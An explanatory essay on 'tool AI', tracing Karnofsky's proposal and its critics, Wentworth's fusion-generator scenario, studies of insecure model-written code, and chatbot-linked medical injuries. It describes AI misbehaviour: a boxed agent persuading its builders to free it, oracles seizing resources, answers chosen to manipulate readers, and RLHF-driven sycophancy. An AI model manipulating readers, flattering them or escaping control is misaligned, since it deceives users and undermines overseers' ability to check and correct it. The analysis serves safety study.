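# Failures of tool AI: how systems that only answer questions can still cause harm

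## What a tool AI is and why it was expected to be safe

A tool AI is an artificial intelligence system that computes and displays information or plans, leaving all action to its users. An agent, by contrast, selects and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. A program that only recommends buying a share is a tool, but it would be an agent if it also placed the order. The difference matters in AI safety because many of the field's oldest worries are about machines that pursue a goal by acting on the world without anyone's approval, and these worries seem not to apply to a machine that never acts.

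Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI on the discussion site LessWrong, whose entry on the subject credits him with coining the term. Donors kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute, a small charity that expected someone to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer far more capable than people in every relevant way. The institute wanted to work out beforehand how to give such a machine goals that people could live with. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the charity. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% even if the institute finished its design, had a hundred of the world's best-qualified people check it, and then switched the machine on. Nobody would have tried the design out first, and "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback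 loops." He thought a tool would provide that feedback.

### Two programs that differ in one line

Holden Karnofsky's example of a tool AI was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and shows the best one. The driver can change the settings to see another route, send the route to a friend, or ignore it.

Karnofsky generalised this into two sets of instructions. Both start with the same calculation. Given a fixed body of data D and a parameter P that the user wants to be high, the program finds the best-scoring action:

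A* = the action A that maximises P, according to D

After calculating the highest-scoring action, A*, an agent executes it, while a tool displays it along with its probable intermediate results and the other actions that scored well. If programmers can write the calculation as a separate step, they can choose whether the program then executes A* or displays it.

Karnofsky gave a fuller version in an earlier email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). He described the tool as a short loop. One function turns the user's request into a scoring rule, another predicts what would follow from each possible action, and the loop selects the action with the highest score. A reporting function then breaks that action into parts and shows predictions for different dates and conditions. Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function would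 have to exceed what people and computers could already do. Tallinn replied that this was the function that worried him, and later called it a rug with all the potential problems underneath. Karnofsky did not see why. To compare several courses of action, a program has to estimate the results of each without performing it, as people routinely do in their heads.

He also described how people would work with such a program, in a comment under *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, the response by the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. The software would compute a policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its likely effects. If the operators studied the printout and the policy looked destructive, they would adjust the parameter and run the program again. If it looked good, they would carry it out by other means, and they would consider automating more of the process only after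 many good rounds. This approach relies for safety on a human in the loop, a person who must approve or carry out what the system suggests.

### Why Karnofsky expected no trickery

The claim that a tool is safe depends on it maximising P only inside its calculation, where it compares actions that nobody has taken. The display step then follows fixed instructions for making the result readable. Deceiving the reader would help only if the reader's reaction raised some number that the program maximises, and this design has no such number. Karnofsky called it a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" anything. He granted that an observer could fit a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a score) to the behaviour of Google Maps, as to any behaviour, but he argued that no such rule drives the program.

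He did not say that tools make no mistakes. A tool can misread a question, or score the options badly and rank the wrong one first. But a careful user has a fair chance of catching such an error, because nothing in the program works to hide it.

The argument looks sound for route maps but gets weaker as answers get longer. A route fits on a screen, but a plan for curing a disease might run to thousands of steps, so whatever writes the summary has to choose which consequences the reader sees. Yudkowsky, in his reply, and Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents*, objected that choosing them well requires predicting how the reader will respond, which brings a goal back into the display step. Karnofsky answered that ordinary developers already build usable displays for programs whose inner workings nobody could read directly.

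Another objection was that a tool may need to gather information to score its options well, and gathering information is a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that the program takes its data set, D, as given, perhaps with a small set of approved queries for fetching more. If more data would help, the program displays a recommendation to collect it, like any other recommendation.

In the emails, a year before he published the tool AI proposal, he agreed with Tallinn that a powerful tool would be "an enormously dangerous entity", since it would serve any aim its owner had. He thought it would be safe in the hands of someone with good intentions who let other people put checks on them, and dangerous with a greedy or malicious user. He therefore accepted misuse as a major risk, but denied that the machine itself would be the source of the danger.

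### Tools as the default

Besides recommending tool AI, Karnofsky argued that people should expect AGI to be a tool unless someone showed why it had to be an agent. He reasoned that nearly all software to date could run in tool mode, and that programs kept overtaking people in new fields while still running that way. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence consists of separable steps: listing possible actions, scoring them, and only then executing any. If so, programmers could leave out the execution.

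Many of Karnofsky's correspondents expected AGI to come from a program that rewrote its own code, and expected that program to become an agent. Karnofsky doubted both claims. He suggested that developers could run a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool at the end. Others told him that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone that reckless was unlikely to apply a theory of safe goals, and that the remedy for such people was security.

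Tallinn thought the forecast was unlikely because it required three things to be true together: the first AGI would be a tool, its calculations would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to build another kind of AGI. He put the chance of all three at less than 10% based on the number of conditions alone, and probably less than 1% after weighing the rest of the evidence. Karnofsky said that Tallinn had captured his main intuitions, though he would have phrased them differently. By the end, the two were arguing less about programming than about what the owners of a powerful predictor would choose to do with it.

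Other critics attacked the premise about software. Yudkowsky pointed out that most code runs without anyone's approval, as when a car applies stability control. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued that agents would be more capable and worth more money. Branwen's objection appears in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a 2023 look back at the forecast.

### Three systems under one name

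In much of the debate, participants misunderstood each other because they had different machines in mind. The usual word for a question-answering AI is "oracle". In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom define an Oracle AI as one "that does not act in the world except by answering questions." That definition describes the system's output but doesn't specify whether the system has a goal or what the goal is. At least three designs fit the definition.

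One design is Karnofsky's tool, which has no goal of its own. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a discussion thread about the proposal, reduced it to a function that receives a list of options with their values and returns the number of the best option. The user supplies the values each time and decides what to do with the result. The argument that the system would not trick its user applies only to this design. The remaining risks are error, omission, misuse and careless reliance.

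An oracle with the goal of answering well differs from a tool, which reports which plans score highest on the question's criterion, P. Such an oracle has a lasting stake in good answers, so it has a motive to change things outside the current question. One commenter under Armstrong's post drew this contrast but doubted it would hold up once worked out in full. Tallinn's worries are mostly about this kind of oracle. He feared a system that would convert the planet into computing hardware to produce or test an answer. As a test for designers, he proposed imagining that the oracle is asked something extremely hard, such as whether a given program will ever halt. The system prefers a future in which it has the answer, so the designer should be able to name the mechanism that keeps its efforts from doing damage. Yudkowsky had already argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a powerful optimiser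 that does not share human values is frightening "even if it only 'wants to answer questions'." Neither argument applies to a program that has no preference about the future.

The last design is an agent with some other goal, which its builders have confined to a text channel. Karnofsky read *Thinking inside the box* as a paper about this design, "an agent trapped in a box". The danger specific to this design is escape, because the agent can use its answers to persuade its builders to give it more power. The builders defend against this with physical isolation, resets and limits on what the agent may read.

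Karnofsky could tell these designs apart by looking at the code, because he imagined programmers writing the calculation and the display separately. Developers of modern language models write neither. They train a very large network on text and then on people's ratings of its replies, and the network learns any scoring and presenting together from that training. Karnofsky had allowed that some paths to AGI, such as a black-box copy of a human mind, might rule out a tool mode. A trained network is not a copy of a human mind, but it is also a black box. An observer who sees only its answers cannot easily tell which of the three designs it resembles, and so cannot simply assume that the argument against trickery applies to it.

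### From question to outcome

All three designs affect the world by the same path:

question → answer → reader's belief → reader's action → outcome

A system that has no power to act cannot cause outcomes directly, but it can still affect them through people who believe its answers and act on them. Suppose a driver asks a map program for the fastest way to the station. The program shows a side street, and the driver takes it and catches the train. Several hundred other drivers use the same program, and the street, which has a school on it, fills with cars. The program made no error and took no action, yet its answers changed the traffic.

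Harm can arise at any point between the question and the action. The person asking may want to do damage. A correct answer may leave out a consequence that nobody asked about. Training may favour answers for their effect on the reader. A forecast may change the event it predicts once people believe it. Readers may stop checking the answers, or many may act on the same advice at the same time. Someone may also connect the system so that its answers trigger actions without a person reading them first.

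These routes need separate evidence. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that each step in a causal pathway requires its own argument, and that support for one step does not carry over to the whole pathway. For example, an experiment in which a chatbot changes people's opinions does not by itself show that they act differently. They also note that human misuse can cause severe harm through systems with little autonomy, as Karnofsky concedes.

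Some early work on machine-learning safety set aside the harm that systems could cause through their answers alone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose lead author, Dario Amodei, had taken part in a 2011 phone call between Karnofsky and Tallinn, treats growing autonomy as something that makes accidents worse. It states that systems that only output a recommendation, "such as speech systems, typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm", whereas machines that run industrial processes can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee. This contrast assumes that a person who reads a recommendation can correct it.

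Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), at the AI company DeepMind, disputed this in *Alignment of Language Agents*. They distinguished "delegate agents", which take physical actions on someone's behalf, from "language agents", which can only produce text. (Many of their language agents would count here as tools or oracles.) They argued that if designers make mistakes in the training data or the training objective, a system that only writes can still deceive or manipulate its readers, produce harmful content, or exploit loopholes in its objective. Their argument applied to the systems of their own day because it did not assume a machine of at least human intelligence, as *Thinking inside the box* had. Part of the paper speculates about future systems, and its case that text can do harm is stronger than its case about how often that happens. Kenton and colleagues agreed that language agents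 are arguably safer than delegate agents, but denied that the remaining risk was small enough to neglect.

They also called their own distinction fuzzy, since anyone can connect a language agent's output to machinery. Tallinn had made a similar point in 2011, when he noted that a trivial "master" program can turn an oracle into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and then doing it. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps does not drive a car unless the car's owner connects the two, "something that is neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person." Connecting language models to other software has since proved both easy and tempting. The same model is a chatbot when a person reads each reply, and an agent when ordinary code around it, known as scaffolding, feeds its outputs back in and passes its commands to a browser or a file system. Whether a system is a tool therefore depends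 on how it is deployed as well as on the model inside. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) ranks such deployments by autonomy and finds that safety concerns grow with each step up, because an agent can start new processes outside the scope of the guardrails people set.

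## Correct answers with consequences nobody asked about

Karnofsky relied on a careful user to catch a tool's mistakes. That safeguard does not help when the answer is correct but causes harm through something the question did not cover.

### The fusion power generator

In the best-known example, *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth imagines asking GPT-N, a future successor to OpenAI's language models, for a fusion generator cheap and simple enough to build in a garage. The design works, he posts the plans online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. He never thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb, though the model would have answered yes. Other people eventually work out how, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear warhead at home.

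The model in this story has no hidden goal, and the user means well. Wentworth's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can take information back once it has spread.
2. People do not fully know what they want and cannot work out every consequence of a large change, so they often do not know which questions to ask.
3. Powerful AI is most valuable on problems too complicated for people, and those are the problems whose hazards people are least likely to see.
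4. Therefore, a system that is safe only when its users ask the right questions is not safe.

The point about information was a reply to people who hoped to make AI safer by restricting it to actions they could undo. Even answering a question, which seems like a very mild action, can't be undone, and an AI that shares no information is useless.

Wentworth compared tool AI to a table saw, which is safe only if the operator uses it safely. That is usually enough for a saw, because anyone can see that the blade could cut a hand. The user of a powerful AI may not see the danger, and Wentworth suggested picturing a two-year-old playing on top of the saw. He also mentioned saws that stop when the blade touches skin, where the designer deals with the hazard once and the operator does not have to avoid it at every cut. He concluded that people could perhaps build safe tool AI, but that its safety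 would have to come from the design.

In the comments he put this in terms of dice. A hazard that the designer handles is one roll, whereas a hazard left to users is a new roll at every use. If each use carries a probability p that someone overlooks a serious hazard, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one such failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at one in ten thousand, fifty thousand uses bring that chance above 99%.

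### How well the premises hold

A commenter objected to the dice analogy, arguing that accident rates have probably fallen for centuries because people learn how accidents happen and take more care, and that they could keep falling towards zero. If p in the formula shrinks fast enough over time, the total risk stays below certainty however many uses follow. This is a fair correction for most technologies. But people learn from accidents only if they survive them and can withdraw the faulty product, and nobody can withdraw a published bomb design. The premise about users therefore depends heavily on the premise about information.

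That premise holds only for some answers. A user who reads a dangerous design in a private chat can still keep it private, and a programmer can patch a faulty program. Even a published design may not be enough to build a weapon. Another commenter pointed out that a bomb-maker also needs materials and concealment, and that governments already watch for unusually heavy electricity use. The same commenter cited a truck driver who built a copy of the Hiroshima bomb from public sources. Someone else objected that the copy was not a weapon because it had no uranium core, but this supports the point about materials. In Wentworth's scenario, this obstacle is absent because anyone can build the generator.

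Wentworth's weakest premise is the one about value. People ask chatbots for many things they could have done themselves, such as a translation or a short script, and the hazards of those are familiar. Wentworth answered that a tool limited to such work gives up the main benefit of powerful AI. He may be right, but his argument then applies only partly to present systems, and applies more strongly as people hand over problems they do not understand.

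Some readers doubted that the story was about AI. Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, asked Wentworth whether a human inventor who spent years on the same generator would set off the same chain of events. Wentworth basically agreed. Byrnes then argued that ordinary measures would reduce the danger: compulsory courses for inventors, structured interviews, and "red teams", groups that look for ways a design could do harm. He did not think these measures would remove the danger completely, but said no AI would either, since none is omniscient. Wentworth replied that the ability to notice problems has to grow with the ability to design things. Inventors' courses would also miss most of the people concerned, because someone who gets a design from a chatbot has no reason to see themselves as an inventor.

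Another commenter read the scenario as a story about misuse, which could be remedied by restricting access to the model. Wentworth thought restriction was necessary, because a model that can design the generator can also design the bomb, but not sufficient, because a small, well-meaning group with sole access could ask for the generator and never think of the bomb.

A commenter also doubted that GPT-3, the model of the day, would produce a working design, because it had learned to continue text. Nearly everything written about fusion reactors either reports that nobody has built one that produces net power or comes from cranks and novelists, so a text predictor would probably produce more of the same. This objection is weaker now that developers also train models on whether their answers work. The commenter's other point has held up better. If 99% of the people who invented such a reactor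 saw the danger and kept quiet, while 1% missed it and published, a model that imitates published text would imitate the careless 1%.

Karnofsky had claimed only that a tool would not work against its user. The scenario is consistent with that claim but shows a risk it does not cover. A tool that answers only what it is asked leaves the user to search for side effects, and the user may be the person least able to do so. If the answer is going to spread, that search has to succeed the first time.

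### Why a willing user may be unable to check

Even a user who asks about consequences may have to take the answer on faith. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* gives two examples. In the first, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, and the player asks why. The full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations, each ending in a position that the program has scored with its own formula, and nobody can read a tree that large. In the second, an oracle supplies a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, but people cannot work out for themselves whether the protein will fold as predicted. Yudkowsky expected designers to respond by requiring understandable plans, which would bring back the problem of a program that chooses its answers partly by their effect on the reader.

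People can check both of these answers without understanding them, by trying the move or making the protein in a laboratory. But a trial reveals only the effects that someone measures, for as long as they measure them. A study that records only whether tumours shrink will miss damage that appears ten years later. Trials therefore leave out the consequences nobody thought of, just as the original question did.

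Other answers are easy to check. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly form a class called NP, and most computer scientists believe that some of them are much harder to solve than to check. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* warns against extending this to problems outside NP. By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so intuitions based on it come from a biased sample.

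Machine-checked proof is about the most reliable form of checking there is. The theorem and its proof are written in a formal language, and a small program tests every step against fixed rules. The reader does not have to follow the proof or trust whatever produced it, but must confirm that the theorem states what they wanted to know. At that point, the reader can miss consequences that the theorem does not cover. For example, a proof that a program sorts a list of patients correctly does not show that the program keeps the list private.

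Wei's other example shows the same gap. He observes that engineers need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while checking that the site works is quick. A few minutes of clicking is good evidence that the site responds correctly to what ordinary users do. It is almost no evidence that the site is secure, because security requires that no input, including those attackers have yet to invent, makes the site do something harmful.

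### Working code with holes in it

This kind of harm is easiest to measure in software, because researchers can test separately whether a program does what the user wanted and whether an attacker can break it. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) turned each of 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages into three tasks: fill in a missing function, write a whole file, or rebuild a larger part of the project. The instructions for these 450 tasks described what the code should do and never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and replayed an actual attack against the running program.

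The six leading models in the study produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced code that was both working and secure on 25.1% of them, and the other models did so on 16.4% to 24.7%. The models ran as agents that could build and test the project unaided, but the researchers graded only the finished code, which a user could also have got from a chatbot.

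In one task, models had to write a service that imports uploaded archives and reads each entry as YAML, a common text format for structured data. Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, wrote 207 lines, ran 33 checks of its own, and found and fixed a bug. Its service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used the standard YAML reader, which lets an uploaded file control what kinds of object the program creates. Two other models used a restricted reader and passed every test, but a user trying the import feature would have noticed no difference between their services and Kimi-K3's.

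The kinds of flaw matter more to Wentworth's argument than the totals. The models did best on memory safety, where 34.3% of attempts were working and secure. The defence there is a local check that careful programmers include anyway. The models nearly always failed when the defence was a policy that the instructions never stated. Only 0.7% of attempts were working and secure for flaws that reveal information to the wrong people, and 2.4% for flaws that let an outsider direct a server's requests to forbidden destinations. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models write secure code as a side effect of writing good code, and do not anticipate how people will use or attack it.

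When their security experts examined 120 failed attempts, they found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol had often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. This is close to what the commenter had predicted about a model that learns from careless authors.

The researchers picked places where human programmers had already gone wrong, and for the public vulnerabilities they favoured the hardest cases, so these percentages do not describe AI-written code in general. They also did not run a human comparison. But the study shows that a program can pass every test of what the user asked for and still be open to attack, and that this is the usual result when the task contains a known trap.

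### Harm from medical answers

Medicine has no equivalent of those hidden tests, so the evidence comes from individual cases. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold.

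A man had read that table salt, which is sodium chloride, was bad for him. He could only find advice about reducing sodium, so he decided to experiment on himself by eliminating chloride. After reading in a ChatGPT response that bromide can replace chloride, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. His blood bromide reached 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. The laboratory's routine test was misleading at first because it counts bromide as chloride. He spent three weeks in hospital, recovered, and was still well two weeks after he left.

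The doctors never saw his chat log, so nobody can know what ChatGPT told him. They suspect the answer concerned some other use, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its reply also included bromide. It noted that context matters, but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know, which they presumed a medical professional would do. If the patient saw a similar answer, it was correct for some purposes but dangerous for his. He also had a restrictive diet, several vitamin deficiencies and a plan of his own, so the chatbot was one cause among several.

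Newer cases have the same weakness as evidence. De Sarkar (2026), in *Delhi man self-administers HIV preventive drugs on AI advice, critical*, reports that a 45-year-old man followed a chatbot's advice and bought a 28-day course of drugs for preventing HIV after exposure, without a prescription. After seven days he developed Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a rare reaction that destroys skin and mucous membranes. A doctor who prescribes such drugs can watch for a reaction and stop the treatment. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1281* records an allegation from Hyderabad that a man with diabetes followed a chatbot's zero-salt diet until the sodium in his blood fell dangerously low. Without the conversations, nobody can tell whether the chatbots left out the danger or the men ignored a warning. The cases make it credible that a chatbot's answer can lead to injury, but they cannot show how often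 this happens.

Chatbots may no longer make the bromide mistake. In October 2026, Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots for *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, and none repeated the error. He judged that the problem was now what the answers left out. This was one writer's informal test, but it fits the results on code, where the visible part of the answer is usually good.

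### Training models to volunteer hazards

In Wentworth's story the model could have identified the danger, so the obvious remedy is to train models to mention hazards unasked. A commenter on his post tried a version of this by giving GPT-3 the generator request with and without an added safety clause. Both outputs included a safety mechanism, but it appeared sooner with the clause. Another commenter proposed a stricter rule, "consent-based helpfulness", under which the system would have to believe that the user wants something and understands what it implies. Before handing over the generator, it would discuss the consequences for society until the user had clearly understood and approved of them.

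In 2025, OpenAI told Live Science that it was working to train its products to prompt users to seek professional advice (*Man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting out table salt ended up hospitalized*). But a warning does little good if the dangerous answer follows it. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), a study of how three language models answer questions about eating disorders, found responses that opened with a caution or a recommendation to see a specialist and then gave dietary advice that was often unsafe.

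A lawsuit against OpenAI raises a similar problem. The parents of Sam Nelson, who died at 19, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take Xanax for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026). They allege that those two substances and alcohol killed him. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* notes that the complaint also quotes the chatbot warning him about a different combination of drugs. If the allegations are accurate, ChatGPT could warn about hazards without being asked but did so unreliably.

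The remedy also assumes that the model can find the hazard once somebody raises the subject. Wentworth took this for granted, but the research on code suggests that he was too optimistic. Wu and colleagues repeated their test on four models, adding a sentence to each task that asked for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. Most of the code was still insecure, although the share that was both working and secure rose by 15 to 21 percentage points for three of the models, reaching 46.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol, and by about one point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

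Other studies differ on how much it helps to ask for secure code. In *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026), security-minded prompts cut vulnerability rates by 37% to 45%, depending on the model, though less reliably where the requested function conflicted with safe practice. In *Broken by Default* (2026), which used 50 prompts and five older models, a similar instruction lowered the average rate only from 64.8% to 60.8%. *SecureForge* (2026) reports that even when the prompt named the weaknesses being checked for, code that passed its tests was still vulnerable more than 13% of the time.

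*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports an apparently better result with detailed security requirements. Attacks failed against 86% of the working programs that models wrote with these requirements, compared with 65% without them. But the sample was small, and the number of programs that were both working and secure barely changed, from 17 of 28 without the requirements to 18 of 28 with them. The studies use different models, tasks and definitions of a vulnerability, so their results can't be meaningfully combined into one figure for how much asking for secure code helps. Asking did not eliminate vulnerabilities in any of the studies.

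A second model may find flaws that the first one missed. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argues that a person who cannot find the bugs in a large program can still judge whether a bug is real once a model has pointed it out. This would turn an open-ended search into a series of small checks. The results of Wu and colleagues give some idea of how much a second model could help, because different models avoided different flaws. At least one of the six models wrote working, secure code on 44% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best single model, but all six failed on the rest.

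Preventing some of those failures may require information that isn't in the code. Even with the reminder, the models rarely protected data that a program should withhold or blocked destinations that it should refuse. The organisation that will run the program determines which data are private and which destinations are off limits. A model could ask about both before writing the code, but somebody who knows the organisation would have to answer.

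## Answers chosen for their effect on the reader

In the cases so far, a model left something out and the reader did not notice, but nothing in the system favoured the omission. A system can also favour an answer for its effect on the reader. Its errors then tend to produce whatever reaction its design or training rewards. A careful reader is a weak safeguard against such errors, because an answer that readers recognise as misleading earns no reward.

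Karnofsky argued that a tool could not choose answers for their effect on the reader, because the step that displays its results does not maximize any quantity. His critics disputed this on theoretical grounds, years before there was a capable chatbot to test it on.

### How to score an explanation

Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed a program, which Karnofsky called "the Google Maps AGI", that predicts the outcome of every possible action and reports the action whose outcome scores highest. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky counted four parts of this program that he called "magical", meaning only that nobody had described how they work. These parts understand what the user wants, model the world, plan, and explain the result.

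Planning is harder than it looks in the loop, because no real program can try everything. Yudkowsky's example was Rubik's Cube, where a computer can work out the exact result of any sequence of moves. Researchers still needed 15 years to prove that some position takes at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20. On an open-ended question, a program will return a good answer that its search happened to reach, and the scoring rule only partly determines which one. Two plans with nearly equal scores may differ in everything the rule leaves out, so the user depends on the explanation to learn what the chosen plan involves.

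A designer who wants the most helpful explanation needs a measure of help, and Yudkowsky considered three.

One measure of an answer's effect is how accurate the reader's beliefs are afterward. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will soon die, unavoidably, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction true and removes the disease at no cost. The prediction may have been false until the patient read it. Systems scored on their forecasts have the same problem.

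If the designer scores an explanation by how good the outcome is, a false statement scores well whenever acting on it leads to a result that the program counts as good. If a patient would refuse a useful operation after hearing the real odds, the program would give better odds. This helps the patient only if the program's measure of a good outcome is correct, and the patient no longer has the information to check whether it is.

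The last measure was the reader's happiness. It rewards anything that makes the reader happy, including persuading the reader to take drugs.

Yudkowsky did not claim that any one of these failures was certain. A designer could combine the measures and demand an accurate explanation that leads to a good outcome. This would rule out both the false odds and the patient's death, but only if the program can recognise a good outcome. Karnofsky had hoped that a tool would not need that ability.

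Armstrong described a similar problem in *Tools versus agents*. If a superintelligent program were asked to prevent human suffering, its most efficient plans would consist of steps such as funding one laboratory, emailing a politician or typing a series of commands, rather than options clearly labelled "kill all humans" or "cure all diseases". Nobody could tell from the steps what they would lead to. People would therefore judge the summary instead of the plan, which is why Armstrong concluded that "the summary ability is nearly the entirety of the problem".

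Armstrong wrote that if a summary counts as good when people in the future would agree that it was good, a plan that rewires people's minds until they agree can rank first, with the summary "cure all humans". A definition that ignores people's reactions avoids this problem, but the program will sacrifice anything the designers forgot to include, such as people's control over their own lives. Designers cannot fix the definition by comparing sample summaries, because they do not know which plans the samples describe. Armstrong thought that practising on toy problems and making spot checks would be better than nothing but not much of a safeguard.

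He also noticed that most plans would work better with the program's continued help. Plans that bring the user back for more advice would therefore score higher, even though being consulted again was not one of the program's goals.

### Whether the reader's reaction counts

Some of Armstrong's readers thought he had given the tool a motive it does not have, since it only reports which plans score highest on P, the user's criterion. One complained that he had assumed an opaque machine. People understand how a spam filter works well enough to adjust it, even if they cannot interpret each of its settings. Karnofsky likewise expected a tool to offer "transparent views" into its reasoning, according to *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. But another commenter in Armstrong's thread pointed out that nearly every learning method then in use was harder to interpret than that kind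 of spam filter. Today's language models are even harder to interpret than those methods were.

A comment on Karnofsky's objection points to the source of the disagreement. The prediction function could answer either of two questions about an action A:

- What happens if people carry out A?
- What happens if this program outputs A?

If a program ranks plans by what would happen if people carried them out, a seductive description doesn't raise a plan's rank, because the ranking already assumes that people will follow it. Such a description can help a great deal if the program instead ranks its possible answers by what would happen after someone reads them, because that forecast includes the reader's response. When engineers ask for a sturdy bridge, the first program looks for the sturdiest design. The second ranks a weaker design that the engineers will accept above a stronger one that they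 will reject, and it ranks an answer higher if making the design sound better than it is would help win them over. Another commenter saw an advantage in this, arguing that a program that considers what operators will accept would not propose killing everyone, since they would refuse.

The dispute therefore depends on whether the reader's reaction affects which outputs the system selects. It has no effect in the program Karnofsky described, so he was right about that program. But as Yudkowsky and Armstrong argued, it does have an effect as soon as designers use people's responses to define a good explanation.

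For some tasks, designers can easily prevent a system from choosing answers for their effect on the reader. A commenter described a program that receives a set of axioms and a statement, gets more reward the faster it proves or disproves the statement, and returns to its initial state after each problem. The program has a goal, but it has no information about people, and a proof is correct whether or not anyone likes it. Advice about health, money or a quarrel with a friend has no such test, and the easiest judge to use is the person who reads it.

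### How ratings become a reward

Chatbot developers use people's reactions to train their models. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) object that training on human feedback explicitly rewards outputs for their effects on evaluators, and they propose a form of training that never uses such effects. Because the reactions shape the model during training, the finished model may keep giving the kinds of answers that earned good ratings without any plan to please anyone.

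One such habit is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically how ratings can produce it. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training on ratings, and it works as follows:

1. A language model writes two or more replies to the same prompt, x.
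2. A person marks the reply they prefer.
3. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each reply y a number r(x, y). They adjust it until the differences between these numbers predict people's choices:

   chance that people prefer y to y′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

4. Developers train the language model to write replies with a high r, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of each reply is proportional to

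   old probability × e^(β · r(x, y))

   where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

A rater can judge a reply without knowing whether it is true. If raters like agreement slightly more than correction, the reward model gives agreement a slightly higher score, and the last step can turn that small difference into a large change in behaviour. Suppose raters choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one 60% of the time, and the original model agrees with a mistaken user in 20% of its replies. The formula raises that share to 27% if β is 1, and to 65% if β is 5.

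The same mathematics implies that harder training usually makes the model less sycophantic if corrections earn higher rewards than agreement, although a few agreeing replies with extremely high rewards can reverse the effect. Training also has little agreement to amplify if the model almost never agreed with the mistake before training.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreeing with a user over correcting them. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to a correct answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt. They then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. Correcting replies had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing replies did on roughly 30% to 40%. When the researchers generated more and more replies and kept only the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased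 on the prompts where agreement scored higher and decreased on the others.

Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, as when a chatbot user clicks the thumbs-up button.

### What chatbots and their raters do

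Early evidence came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error in their analysis, although they could identify the real author when asked. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when users challenged its answers.

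Sharma and colleagues also looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred, though no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. They then tested Claude 2's reward model, which scored persuasive agreement with a misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the model still scored agreement higher in 45% of cases.

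These results are evidence that ratings contribute to sycophancy, but not that they are its only cause. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so its earlier training probably contributed too.

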